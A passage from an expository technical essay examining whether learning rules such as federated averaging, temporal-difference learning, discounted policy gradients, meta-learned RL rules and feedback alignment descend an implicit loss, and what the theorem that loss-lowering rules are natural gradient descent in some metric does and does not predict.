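The average of the two client losses is lowest at θ = 0.75, but the server's model converges to about 0.60, where the surrogate loss is lowest. If the server starts at 0.75, the average task loss rises from 0.188 to 0.210 while the surrogate loss falls. The second client's loss is three times as steep as the first's, but this matters less once that client's model has nearly reached its own minimum. With more local steps, the endpoint moves further towards 0.5, the midpoint between the clients' separate minima. As with weight decay, training doesn't end at the minimum of the stated loss, but here nobody deliberately chose the difference between the stated and surrogate losses.

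The surrogate loss exists whenever the clients' losses are quadratic, in any number of parameters, because a quadratic has the same Hessian everywhere. It also exists when each client's loss is a sum of separate functions of the individual parameters. Generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, have losses of the form Σᵢ σ(θ·zᵢ), where the vectors zᵢ are the training examples. For these models, Charles and Rush proved that repeated gradient steps remain conservative if the zᵢ are mutually orthogonal, since the problem then splits into separate one-dimensional ones. This condition is severe, because at most N nonzero examples can be mutually orthogonal in a model with N parameters, and real data sets rarely contain even two that are exactly orthogonal.

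Convexity does not guarantee that a gradient field composed with itself is conservative. Charles and Rush show this with e^x + e^(x+y), a sum of two convex functions. The composition is conservative for each function alone but not for their sum. Two steps of gradient descent on the sum also give a non-conservative update, because the Hessians before and after a step never commute. The Hessian combines two fixed, non-commuting matrices in proportions 1 to e^y, and every step lowers y.

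If the client losses are smooth and strongly convex, and fields of up to k steps are conservative, the surrogate exists and is strongly convex too. This let Charles and Rush apply textbook results on gradient descent to the server, and they found that adding momentum there reaches the same endpoint faster. It is still largely unknown how good that endpoint is for the original task.

Without a surrogate loss, the server may never settle. Charles and Rush give an example with two clients and two parameters. The first client's loss has narrow valleys with minima at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the second's has valleys with minima at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and both losses are flat elsewhere. Suppose each client runs until it reaches a minimum, or stays where it is if it starts in a flat region. From (0, 1), only the second client moves, to (−1, 1), and the server averages the two positions to get (−0.5,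 1). Now both clients are in valleys, and they end at (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose average is (−1, 0). The server then passes through (−1, −0.5), (0, −1), (0.5, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and returns to (0, 1) after eight rounds. Charles and Rush report that smaller server steps change only the period. Each client descends its own loss throughout, but no function could decrease at every round of the cycle, because the server returns to where it started. The clients' losses are non-convex and have kinks where the valleys meet the flat regions, and Charles and Rush leave open whether better-behaved losses can produce such cycles.

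### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states, chooses actions and receives rewards. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference learning estimates these values by comparing each estimate with the next one. If x(s) is a list of features of state s and the estimate is θ·x(s), then after moving from s to s′ with reward r, the basic version, TD(0), makes the update

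u = [r + γθ·x(s′) − θ·x(s)] x(s).

The bracket is the surprise: the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the estimate for the old one. Barnard showed in 1993 that this update is not the gradient of any function. Differentiating it gives

J = γ x(s)x(s′)ᵀ − x(s)x(s)ᵀ.

The second term is symmetric, but the first is symmetric only if γ = 0 or the two feature vectors are parallel. The estimate for the earlier state responds to the estimate for the later one, but not the reverse.

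Individual updates are noisy, so the usual analysis, described in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (Karmakar, 2020), follows the average update. Averaging can restore the symmetry. If every state has its own parameter, so that θₛ is the estimate for state s, the off-diagonal entry of J for states s and s′ is γ times the frequency of moves from s to s′. J is then symmetric if moves in both directions are equally frequent for every pair of states, and such a process is called reversible. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) also notes that the average TD update is an exact gradient in a reversible process. At the other extreme is an agent that always goes round three states in the same order. With γ = 0.9, its off-diagonal entries are 0.3 one way and 0 the other, and its asymmetry score A is 0.22, more than twenty times that of any trained network in the table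 above.

TD(0) nevertheless works under known conditions. If the features are linear and the agent learns from its own behaviour, it converges to a single resting point θ*. One can see why by separating J into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part K, so that

u = S(θ − θ*) + K(θ − θ*).

The first term is the negative gradient of a quadratic function. The second is always perpendicular to the line from θ* to θ, so it turns the path sideways without changing the distance to θ*. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* calls this kind of update a splitting of the quadratic's gradient. Any linear rule with a resting point can be split this way, but for TD(0) the distance shrinks because the quadratic is bowl-shaped. With nonlinear networks there is no such guarantee, and TD can diverge.

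There is another way to connect TD with a loss. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) points out that each TD update is a gradient step on the squared error between the estimate and a target, r plus γ times the next estimate, provided that one treats the target as a constant. After the step, one recomputes the target and starts again with a new loss. Write ℓ(θ; τ) for such a loss, where τ is the target. The update is −∇ℓ with τ fixed, but τ in fact depends on θ, and so

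J = −∂²ℓ/∂θ² − (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂τ)(∂τ/∂θ).

The first term is symmetric. The second need not be, and all of TD's asymmetry comes from it.

A loss with a frozen target doesn't count as an implicit loss, because every update rule has one. For any rule u, let the target be the point the rule moves to next, τ = θ + u(θ), and let ℓ = ½‖θ − τ‖². With τ frozen, −∇ℓ equals u(θ). This works even for the rule that rotates θ by 90 degrees. The loss changes at every step, so it doesn't show where the run as a whole is going.

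### The discounted policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly. The parameters θ determine the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to increase the expected discounted return, the sum of rewards with the reward at time t multiplied by γᵗ. The exact gradient of this quantity is a sum over time steps. In each term, the discount γᵗ multiplies the change that would make the chosen action more likely, scaled by the discounted return that follows the action. Most implementations leave out the outer γᵗ and keep only the discounting inside the later returns. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the shortened update is the gradient of some other objective. (These methods climb an objective, which is the same as descending its negative.)

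They first showed that the update can be written as

F(θ) = Σₛ d(s)∇V(s),

where V(s) is the discounted value of state s, and d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to it. Each ∇V(s) is a true gradient. The weights, however, depend on θ, because the agent's behaviour determines which states it visits. This is the blend of gradient fields with varying proportions that also makes a flow-matching field asymmetric.

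Their counterexample needs only two states. In the first, the agent either moves on to the second or ends the episode, with no reward in either case. In the second, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The probabilities of the good actions are σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The update is

F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂).

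The off-diagonal entries of F's Jacobian are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). They differ at every θ whenever γ is below 1, so F is not a gradient on any region, however small.

The failure is real in the Euclidean metric but harmless in this example. Dividing the first component by γ turns the field into the gradient of σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), the probability of earning the reward. The rule therefore climbs the right objective, with a slightly lower learning rate for θ₁. Something similar holds whenever each state has its own parameters, the agent can reach every state and γ is above 0. Dropping γᵗ then multiplies each state's components of the true gradient by a positive number, so the update is still steepest ascent on the discounted return in a metric that varies with θ.

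The problem becomes serious when states share parameters, as they do in any neural network. Nota and Thomas give an example in which a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action a₁ in every state. In the first state, a₁ gives a reward of 1 and a₂ gives −1. In the second, a₁ gives −2 and then leads to a reward of 100, while a₂ gives 2 and then leads to a reward of −100. Always choosing a₁ is best. But with γ = 0, the update counts only immediate rewards, and it gives both states equal weight. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so p falls towards zero and the agent approaches the worst possible policy under both the discounted and undiscounted objectives.

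Because this disastrous rule has only one parameter, it is an exact gradient. Its implicit objective is −2p, while the discounted return is 2p − 1 and the undiscounted return is 198p − 99, so climbing the objective lowers both returns. Passing the symmetry test is therefore no sign that a rule serves the task, and the two-state rule behaves well even though it has no Euclidean objective.

Nota and Thomas also examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight leave out the outer discount, and only one of the accompanying papers points this out. Two of the papers contain false claims that the update is a gradient of the stated objective. In an October 2026 revision, they specify that the theorem covers the average update, summed over an episode, with exact values and data from the current policy. It does not cover methods that rescale the gradient or reuse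 old data. It is also consistent with an algorithm such as PPO following the gradient of a loss on one fixed batch, because that loss also holds something fixed. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) accepts the negative result and treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

### Reinforcement-learning rules found by meta-training

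People wrote all the rules so far by hand. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, meta-trained one, which they call Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). The agent outputs its action probabilities and, for each state, a prediction vector y of 30 numbers to which the designers assign no meaning. An LSTM reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards in time. At each step it outputs a number π̂, which says how strongly to encourage or discourage the action taken, and a target ŷ for the prediction. The agent then changes its parameters in the direction

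∇log π(a|s)·π̂ − α_y∇KL(y‖ŷ),

averaged over its experience, where KL measures the mismatch between two probability distributions and α_y sets the weight of the second term.

The network outputs two quantities that go into a formula the designers wrote, rather than a loss or a change in the parameters. One reason for this design is to let the same rule train agents in quite different environments, which is possible because the network receives rewards, predictions and the probability of the chosen action, but not the observations or the set of possible actions. Oh and colleagues also wanted meta-training to determine what an agent should predict. LPG was meta-trained only on toy problems such as small grid worlds, yet it exceeded human performance on 14 Atari games. A variant that received a conventional value function did much worse on the training environments.

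This design does not guarantee an implicit loss. With π̂ and ŷ frozen, each update is a gradient step, but the network computes both from the agent's current outputs, so the second term in the Jacobian returns. We should expect the Jacobian to be asymmetric because the LSTM runs backwards, which makes the target for a state depend on the predictions for later states but not earlier ones. If each state has its own parameters and the agent visits no state twice, the Jacobian has nonzero entries on one side of the diagonal and zeros on the other, unless the network's output does not depend on the later predictions. Oh and colleagues found that LPG does use them, much as TD does. As with TD, averaging over many runs could restore the symmetry in a reversible environment, but most tasks are not reversible.

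*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* acknowledges that a rule of this kind could in principle cycle or diverge, and tests whether LPG does. In each of 128 grid worlds, with the policy fixed, LPG updated two different random sets of predictions and brought both to almost the same values. This is good evidence of a stable resting point, but it does not show that the path there descends a Euclidean loss, since TD(0) converges in the same way without one.

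Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) introduced DiscoRL, the successor to LPG, in the *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Its strongest version, Disco103, was meta-trained on 103 environments and performs well on games outside that set. They describe the network as defining the loss function for the agent's policy and predictions, and they chose a network because it is more flexible than handwritten equations. *GREMLIN* (2026), which meta-trains the same kind of rule in randomly generated environments, explains that the network reads actions, rewards and the agent's predictions and produces desired action probabilities and predictions, and that the update moves the agent's outputs towards them. For one of these outputs, a distribution over 600 bins, the mismatch is measured by cross-entropy, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent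 Adaptation* (2026). The "loss" is therefore the mismatch with a target that changes as the agent changes, so, as with TD, its existence does not guarantee that the updates descend a fixed function.

A search can also produce a loss directly. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Google Research, 2021) represents each candidate algorithm as a graph of simple operations that outputs a number, which the agent minimises by gradient descent. The paper uses this form because researchers can read the graph, analyse it like a hand-written algorithm and reuse its parts. The form guarantees an implicit loss if the data are fixed and the gradient passes through the whole graph. The guarantee does not hold if the agent treats a target in the graph as constant and later refreshes it, or if the data change with the agent's behaviour.

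Whether DiscoRL performs gradient descent on an implicit loss can be tested, because the weights of Disco103 are public. One could apply the random-vector estimate of ‖J − Jᵀ‖² to an agent trained by Disco103, using a fixed batch of experience. Freezing the targets would provide a control, because the same update is then an exact gradient.

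## Why almost any rule that learns is gradient descent in some metric

The tanh rule lowers the task loss at every small step, yet it fails the symmetry test in the ordinary metric. If we can choose the metric after seeing the updates, with a different matrix M at every θ, the test excludes very few rules. For any loss L and any θ where ∇L is not zero, the update has the form u = −M⁻¹∇L for some metric M exactly when L is falling along u.

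The calculation in the first section proves one direction. If such an M exists, L falls at the rate ∇LᵀM⁻¹∇L, which is positive. To prove the other direction, we need to construct M.

### Building the metric

Let y = −∇L, so that the loss falls at the rate yᵀu. We want a symmetric positive definite M with Mu = y, because this is the same equation as u = −M⁻¹∇L. Take

M = yyᵀ/(yᵀu) + B,

where B is any symmetric matrix that sends u to zero and is positive definite on the subspace orthogonal to u. Then

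Mu = y(yᵀu)/(yᵀu) + Bu = y.

To see that M is positive definite, take any nonzero x and compute

xᵀMx = (xᵀy)²/(yᵀu) + xᵀBx.

Neither term is negative. The second is zero only if x is a multiple of u, in which case the first is positive. The only condition on the rule is that yᵀu > 0.

Surace and colleagues describe the same construction geometrically. They choose a metric that makes u perpendicular to the contour of L, with a squared length equal to the rate at which L falls. Lengths and angles within the contour can be chosen freely, and B encodes that choice. In their mountaineer analogy, any route that always descends crosses the contours at right angles on some suitably distorted map.

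Every valid metric has this form. Suppose M is a metric with Mu = y, and define B as M − yyᵀ/(yᵀu). Then Bu = y − y = 0. For any x that is not a multiple of u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(xᵀy)² = (xᵀMu)² < (xᵀMx)(uᵀMu) = (xᵀMx)(yᵀu),

and so xᵀBx > 0. Choosing M therefore amounts to choosing B, which takes ½N(N − 1) numbers at every θ. With a thousand parameters, the observed update fixes 1,000 of the metric's 500,500 independent entries and leaves the rest free.

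The result is older than its application to learning. In 1998 McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux showed, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, that any smooth system dx/dt = f with a Lyapunov function V has the form f = K∇V wherever ∇V is not zero (under a mild condition on V). With v short for ∇V, one suitable matrix is

K = (fvᵀ − vfᵀ + (f·v)I)/|v|².

If V strictly decreases, then xᵀKx < 0 for every nonzero x. But K need not be symmetric, so −K⁻¹ need not be a metric. This form was intended for numerical work, since it lets a simulation keep V decreasing over finite time steps.

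Bárta, Chill and Fašangová proved the symmetric version in 2012. Given a continuous vector field and a continuously differentiable strict Lyapunov function, they construct a metric in which the field is gradient descent on that function. The metric varies continuously with position except at fixed points, which need separate treatment. Bárta later extended this to infinite-dimensional systems, including most partial differential equations, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*.

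A 2024 preprint by Shoji and colleagues gives the version for learning rules, with the loss as the Lyapunov function. It was revised and published in *Neural Computation* under the title *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2026). They add to the earlier theorems a proof that no other metrics exist, a formula for the best-behaved one, and extensions to finite steps, noise, changing losses and uneven progress.

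### The best-conditioned metric

Among all these metrics, some are closer to the ordinary one than others. The condition number κ of M is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and it measures how unequally M treats steps of the same Euclidean length in different directions. It is 1 when M is a multiple of the identity. If ψ is the angle between u and y, the smallest condition number that any valid metric can have is

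κ = (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

The reason is that a metric with condition number κ can turn a vector by at most the angle whose sine is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and M has to turn u through the angle ψ to reach the direction of y. Shoji and colleagues show that the choice

B = (yᵀy/yᵀu)(I − uuᵀ/uᵀu)

attains the minimum.

A rule that spirals inward is a good test case because no function has a spiral as its ordinary gradient. Let u = Aθ with A = [[−1, −1], [1, −1]]. The distance from θ to the origin shrinks like e^(−t) while θ turns one radian per unit of time. The Jacobian's off-diagonal entries are −1 and 1, and the asymmetry score is 0.5, higher than that of any field in the earlier table. The loss L = ½|θ|² still falls along every trajectory.

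At θ = (1, 0) the update is (−1, 1) and y = (−1, 0), so yᵀu = 1 and ψ is 45 degrees. The formula gives

M = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]].

Multiplying M by (−1, 1) gives (−1, 0). The eigenvalues of M are 1.71 and 0.29, and their ratio is 5.83, as the formula for κ predicts. Other metrics also work at this point but have larger condition numbers. For example, multiplying B by 10 changes M to [[6, 5], [5, 5]], which still sends u to y but has a condition number of 22.

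The metric has to rotate as θ moves along the spiral. At θ = (0, 1) the best metric is [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]], the same matrix rotated by 90 degrees. No constant metric works for this loss, because it would have to equal −A⁻¹, which is not symmetric. The matrix K from 1998, by contrast, equals A at every θ, so the rotation is visible as the antisymmetric part of K. With a symmetric M, the rotation appears only in how M changes with θ.

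Shoji and colleagues ran a numerical experiment on systems of this kind. For a stable linear system dθ/dt = Aθ, one can find a quadratic loss θᵀPθ that always falls by solving

PA + AᵀP = −Q

for P, where Q is any symmetric positive definite matrix. They set Q = I, simulated the system and computed the eigenvalues of the best metric along the way. The loss fell steadily, while the eigenvalues oscillated because A had complex eigenvalues. (For the spiral above, the recipe gives P = ½I, hence L = ½|θ|², and the eigenvalues of M stay constant because the whole picture merely rotates and shrinks.)

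The condition number also distinguishes between rules that get the same result on the symmetry test. Normalised gradient descent fails that test, but its updates are parallel to y, so κ = 1. For the tanh rule at θ = (1, 0), ψ is about 12 degrees and κ is 1.51. The earlier tailored metric, diag(2.07, 1.31), has a condition number of 1.58, so it is nearly the best available. As ψ grows, κ rises to 13.9 at 60 degrees and about 13,000 at 89 degrees.

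### Finite steps, noise and moving losses

Real optimisers take steps of finite size η. If every step lowers the loss, a version of the construction still works, but with a discrete gradient in place of ∇L. This is a vector ∇̄L that depends on both ends of the step and satisfies

ηu·∇̄L = L(θ + ηu) − L(θ).

Putting ȳ = −∇̄L in the place of y gives a valid metric for a step of any size. The drawback is that a discrete gradient is generally not the gradient of any function. To recover the true gradient at the start of the step, Shoji and colleagues require that L be convex or that the step be short enough:

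η < |ȳ| cos ψ̄/(h|u|).

Here ψ̄ is the angle between ȳ and u, and −h is the lowest eigenvalue of half the Hessian at some point along the step.

An example in the journal version shows that some such condition is necessary. Let L(θ) = −θ + 2 sin θ, and let the rule add 2π to θ at every step, starting from 0. Each step lowers L by 2π, jumping over a hill about 0.68 high. But L has derivative +1 at every point the rule visits, so gradient descent in any metric would move left, while the rule moves right. A learned optimiser could plausibly acquire such jumps, since meta-training does not require steps to start downhill.

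For noisy rules, the theorem applies to the average update, and it requires that the loss fall on average and that η be small. Large noise can lower the average loss even when the average update points uphill. Suppose L = −½θ² and θ = 0.1, and a step adds −0.01 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average step points uphill, toward the peak at 0, but the average loss falls by about 0.5 because the noise scatters θ down both sides of the hill. As η shrinks, the noise's effect on the average loss shrinks like η², while the average update's effect shrinks only like η, so in the limit the loss falls on average only if the average update points downhill.

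Shoji and colleagues handle a loss that changes over time, L(θ, t), by appending t to the parameters and treating (θ, t) as one vector whose last component increases at rate 1. If the total rate of change of L is negative, this vector performs gradient descent on L in some metric. That can be true even of a rule that makes the parameters worse at every moment, because the loss may be falling by itself. For example, suppose L = ½θ² − t, and a rule moves θ away from the minimum at speed 0.5 when θ = 0.5. The motion adds 0.25 per unit of time to the loss, but the passage of time subtracts 1, so the total rate of change is still negative.

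The last extension covers rules whose loss sometimes rises. Suppose there is a time m such that the loss is always lower after m than it was before, L(t + m) < L(t). The average over the coming window,

L_avg(t) = (1/m) ∫ L(s) ds from s = t to t + m,

then falls continuously, since its derivative is [L(t + m) − L(t)]/m. Shoji and colleagues conclude that one may assume without loss of generality that the loss falls monotonically, and they carry on with L.

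But L_avg is a different function. To evaluate it at a given θ, one has to run the rule forward from θ for a time m, so it depends on the rule as well as on the task. The spiral shows how much this matters. Give it the loss L = ½θ₁² + 5θ₂². At θ = (3, 1) this loss is 9.5 and rising at a rate of 8, so no metric makes the spiral gradient descent on L there. After a time π the spiral has made half a turn and L has dropped by a factor of more than 500, which means that the averaged loss falls everywhere. It works out as

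L_avg = 0.258θ₁² + 0.616θ₂² + 0.357θ₁θ₂.

The contours of L are ellipses aligned with the axes, while those of L_avg are tilted. At (3, 1), the gradient of L is (3, 10) and the gradient of L_avg is (1.91, 2.30). For a linear system, the two functions at least have their minimum at the same point. In general, the theorem shows that such a rule performs gradient descent on an implicit loss defined partly by the rule itself, not on the task loss.

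### Feedback alignment

The second experiment concerns a learning rule from neuroscience. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a layered network, sends the output error backward through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Brains probably cannot do this, because each backward connection would have to match the strength of the corresponding forward one. Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2016, sends the error back through fixed random weights instead, and networks still learn.

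It is easy to see when this rule goes downhill. Take a two-layer linear network that turns an input x into hidden values h = W₁x and an output W₂h, with output error e and loss ½|e|². Both methods change W₂ by −ehᵀ. Backpropagation changes W₁ by −W₂ᵀexᵀ, while feedback alignment uses −Rexᵀ with a fixed random matrix R. For a single example this gives

yᵀu = |e|²|h|² + |x|²(W₂ᵀe)·(Re).

The first term is never negative. The second can have either sign at the start of training, and it becomes positive once W₂ has adjusted so that W₂ᵀe and Re point in roughly the same direction. Whenever the sum is positive, there is, by the theorem, a metric in which feedback alignment is gradient descent on the ordinary loss.

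Shoji and colleagues used feedback alignment to train a two-layer linear network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The loss fluctuated because each update used a different minibatch, so they averaged the test loss over 300 steps. This average fell, and they computed the eigenvalues of the best metric for it. The 2024 preprint presented M as the metric that relates the updates of backpropagation to those of feedback alignment. The journal version withdraws this interpretation on the grounds that, with minibatches, the updates do not depend only on the weights.

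Neither experiment could have contradicted the theorem, because a suitable metric exists by algebra whenever the loss falls. The runs do measure the eigenvalues, which indicate how directly each rule moves downhill on the loss.

Shoji and colleagues also propose the condition number as a measure of the quality of the feedback weights, because a large one would imply slow convergence. Their supporting calculation assumes a strongly convex loss and a metric that barely changes along the run, and it arrives at

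|u(t)| ≤ √κ |u(0)| e^(−βt),

where β is a positive number such that H − βM has no negative eigenvalues. Here κ only multiplies the bound, while β sets the rate. And since this is an upper bound, a large value does not show that a rule is slow.

Newton's method shows that a rule can have a high condition number κ and still optimise well. On L = 50x² + ½y² at the point (1, 1), the gradient is (100, 1) and the Newton update is (−1, −1), which reaches the minimum in one full step. The angle ψ is about 44 degrees and κ is 5.67, almost as high as for the spiral. Plain gradient descent has κ = 1 everywhere, yet its learning rate has to stay below 0.02 here, and it takes more than 200 steps to shrink y a hundredfold. The condition number compares a rule with gradient descent in the coordinates the programmer chose, so it changes with the units. If we measure x in units ten times smaller, the contours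 become circles and Newton's method also has κ = 1.

### What remains a conjecture

The theorem fully covers continuous motion along which a differentiable loss strictly decreases. Proofs also cover finite steps, noise, changing losses and uneven progress, under the conditions already given. The broadest claim in the 2024 preprint is the conjecture that any sequence of updates that improves a loss overall, even with setbacks, is natural gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss in some metric. This would include a run that ends with a lower loss than it began with, even if there is no fixed time m after which the loss has always dropped.

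With so much freedom, the conjecture would add little for any single run. For any finite list of distinct parameter settings, there is a smooth function with any desired gradient at each. So a run that never visits the same θ twice is a series of Euclidean gradient steps on some function, whether or not the run improved anything. The conjecture has more content if the new loss must stay close to the original or must work for many runs at once.

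In the journal version, Shoji and colleagues word this differently, predicting that such sequences are steepest descent under some norm. Norms are a more general way to measure the length of a step than metrics, and include, for example, the size of the largest single parameter change. Shoji and colleagues connect this to a 2024 result by Bernstein and Newhouse, that Adam and several other popular optimisers correspond to steepest descent under a fixed norm. They describe their own theorem as a generalisation because it covers any effective optimiser, using a weighted Euclidean norm that depends on the state and the time. But a norm that may change at every step can fit whatever step comes next, so it doesn't give a prediction that could turn out wrong, as a fixed norm can.

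### How little the bare claim predicts

For a given loss L and a given θ, the updates u = −M⁻¹∇L fill the half-space yᵀu > 0, where y = −∇L, which is half of all directions. So saying that a rule is gradient descent on L in some metric is equivalent to saying that it lowers L at every moment, and adds no information about how the rule works.

A rule can be gradient descent in some metric without computing a gradient. For example, a rule could pick a random direction, check which way along it the loss falls, and take a small step that way. In a model with a million parameters, the cosine of the angle between such a step and y is typically about 0.001, and κ is around 4 million, but this blind search is still gradient descent in some metric. Shoji and colleagues take their findings to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. The theorem supports the weaker claim that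 we can always use the gradient of a falling loss to describe the fall.

The loss is an input to the theorem and not a discovery. For the spiral, θ₁² + cθ₂² falls along every trajectory for any c between 0.18 and 5.82, and each of these functions comes with its own metrics. Bárta gives a physical example in the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out. It is gradient descent on the total squared slope of the temperature in the usual metric, and it also descends the total squared temperature in another. A version with two components shows how this works. If

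dθ₁/dt = −θ₁, dθ₂/dt = −4θ₂,

then the rule is gradient descent on ½(θ₁² + 4θ₂²) in the ordinary metric, and on ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) in the metric diag(1, ¼).

Learning rules have the same ambiguity. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) studies a rule that strengthens connections between neurons according to the timing of their spikes, and follows a list of probabilities p that sum to 1. The underlying motion is

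dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − |p|²).

In the ordinary metric, this rule is gradient descent on ¼|p|⁴ − ⅓Σpᵢ³. In the metric diag(1/pᵢ), with the probabilities still constrained to sum to 1, it is gradient descent on −½|p|². Both descriptions are exact. The second is simpler and has a natural interpretation, since its metric is the Fisher metric for such probabilities, but the motion of p alone gives us no reason to prefer either one.

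Even if everyone agrees on the loss, the metric remains open. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) uses the term "Inverse Problem" for finding a metric when the motion and the Lyapunov function are given, and notes that the problem generally has several solutions. Surace and colleagues centre their criticism of gradient theories in neuroscience on this ambiguity. In 2007, researchers used gradient descent to derive a rule for how a neuron adjusts its sensitivity and threshold. Their cost measured how far the neuron's output distribution was from an exponential one. In 2013, others kept the cost but replaced the Euclidean metric with the Fisher metric, and predicted different changes in sensitivity and threshold.

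Data may not resolve such disagreements. A similar theory describes two properties of a synapse, its probability of releasing transmitter and the size of the response to each release. The available measurements fit the Euclidean metric, after suitable normalisation, but Surace and colleagues doubt there are enough to rule out a metric based on energy costs. They conclude that leaving the metric free makes a theory less predictive, and that the choice between such a theory and a plain description of the changes may be a matter of taste.

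### What the claim still excludes

The strongest reply to the charge of triviality is that the theorem covers only steps that go downhill on L, which excludes half of all directions. A rule with no connection to L would go downhill on about half its steps, so a thousand downhill steps in a row are hardly a coincidence. Some rules from the previous section fail this condition. Federated averaging can raise the average client loss, and the one-parameter policy rule lowers the discounted return. No metric makes either of them gradient descent on its stated objective, although both descend some other function. The theorem is therefore somewhat informative when L is the task loss, but much less so when L̃ can be chosen freely as well.

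The angle ψ is therefore worth recording for a learned optimiser. Computing it requires only the update, the full gradient of the task loss at the same θ, and one inner product. If ψ stays below 90 degrees throughout a run, the run is gradient descent on the task loss in some metric, and κ gives the smallest distortion of the ordinary metric that would account for it. If the optimiser has memory, however, the metric must usually depend on that memory as well as on θ, so it no longer describes distances between parameter settings in any ordinary sense.

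As with the symmetry test, the claim regains content when something other than the updates determines the metric. Mirror descent is one such restriction. It takes gradient steps in transformed coordinates, and its metric has to be the Hessian of a single convex function, which means that

∂Mᵢⱼ/∂θₖ = ∂Mᵢₖ/∂θⱼ.

Most metrics do not satisfy this condition, so mirror descent is a proper subset of natural gradient descent, as Shoji and colleagues point out. The difference-of-convex algorithm, which minimises losses of the form g − h where g and h are convex, is another example. According to *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm* (2026), its continuous-time version is gradient descent on g − h in the metric given by the Hessian of g. Anyone who knows how the user split the loss can write down this metric before the first update and then predict the path.

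*Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola et al., 2025) treats learning as a control problem in which the metric is an explicit penalty on how fast the parameters move. Natural gradient descent is one solution. The paper keeps this penalty separate from the curvature of the loss, though other authors often merge the two. If a learner can control its parameters only partly, the best rule in this framework is not a gradient rule. The theorem would still guarantee some metric for any such rule that lowers the loss, but that metric would not be the explicit penalty.

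Frank, an evolutionary biologist, likewise limits how much the metric has to explain. He writes a change in the parameters as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where f is the slope of performance, b collects momentum and shifts in the frame of reference, and ξ is noise. (His M multiplies the slope, so it corresponds to M⁻¹ here.) Whenever the total step goes downhill on the loss, one could absorb b and ξ into the matrix and call the whole step natural gradient descent. Keeping them separate preserves the difference between a rule that rescales the slope and a rule that coasts on its past speed.

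*Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco Gajic, 2025) contrasts most directly with the theorem. It keeps the ordinary metric and adds "curl" terms, which no gradient can have, to test whether the learning dynamics can still reduce a loss. In large linear networks, the zero-error solutions become unstable at a sharp transition, whose location depends on the size of the hidden layer relative to the input. In certain nonlinear networks, the curl terms instead speed up learning. On the side of the transition where learning works, the theorem would relabel any rule that steadily lowers the loss as gradient descent in some metric. It cannot be used to locate the transition, because it assumes that the loss falls.

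## What no choice of metric can hide: rotation, cycles and memory

The construction that rewrites a loss-lowering rule as gradient descent divides by yᵀu, the rate at which the loss falls. This rate is zero at a fixed point, so the construction gives no metric there. This matters, even though a fixed point is a single θ, because successful runs end at one. Many rules that lower a loss at every moment do not count as gradient descent if we also require the metric to be continuous and positive definite at fixed points.

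### Real eigenvalues at a fixed point

Near a fixed point θ*, the Jacobian J describes how small displacements change. An eigenvector of J is a displacement that keeps its direction and grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. A complex eigenvalue means that displacements in some plane rotate.

Suppose that u = −M⁻¹∇L̃ around θ*, where M and L̃ are smooth. Since u is zero at θ*, ∇L̃ is zero there too. Differentiating u gives one term with the second derivatives of L̃ and one with the derivatives of M⁻¹. The latter also contains ∇L̃ as a factor, so it vanishes at θ*, and

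J = −M⁻¹∇²L̃.

This product need not be symmetric, but

M^(½) J M^(−½) = −M^(−½) ∇²L̃ M^(−½)

is, and it has the same eigenvalues as J. They are therefore real, and J has N independent eigenvectors. *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* lists real eigenvalues among the properties of gradient systems in the ordinary metric. Bárta shows that a complex eigenvalue at a fixed point where J is invertible rules out every metric that is continuous there, whatever twice-differentiable loss one pairs with it. The test needs only J, so we can apply it without knowing M or L̃.

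The inward spiral of the previous section, with eigenvalues −1 ± i, is gradient descent everywhere except at the origin, the point it approaches. Its best-conditioned metric depends on the direction of θ but not its length. The matrix on one axis therefore differs from the matrix on the other however close θ comes to the origin, so the metric has no limit there. By Bárta's result, no other choice of metric or loss would avoid this problem.

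For linear rules, the test is also sufficient. Renger and Schindler (2021), in *Gradient flows for bounded linear evolution equations*, proved that dθ/dt = Aθ, with A invertible, is gradient descent in a smooth metric, equilibrium included, exactly when A is diagonalisable with real eigenvalues. In that case A = V⁻¹DV with D diagonal, and one can take

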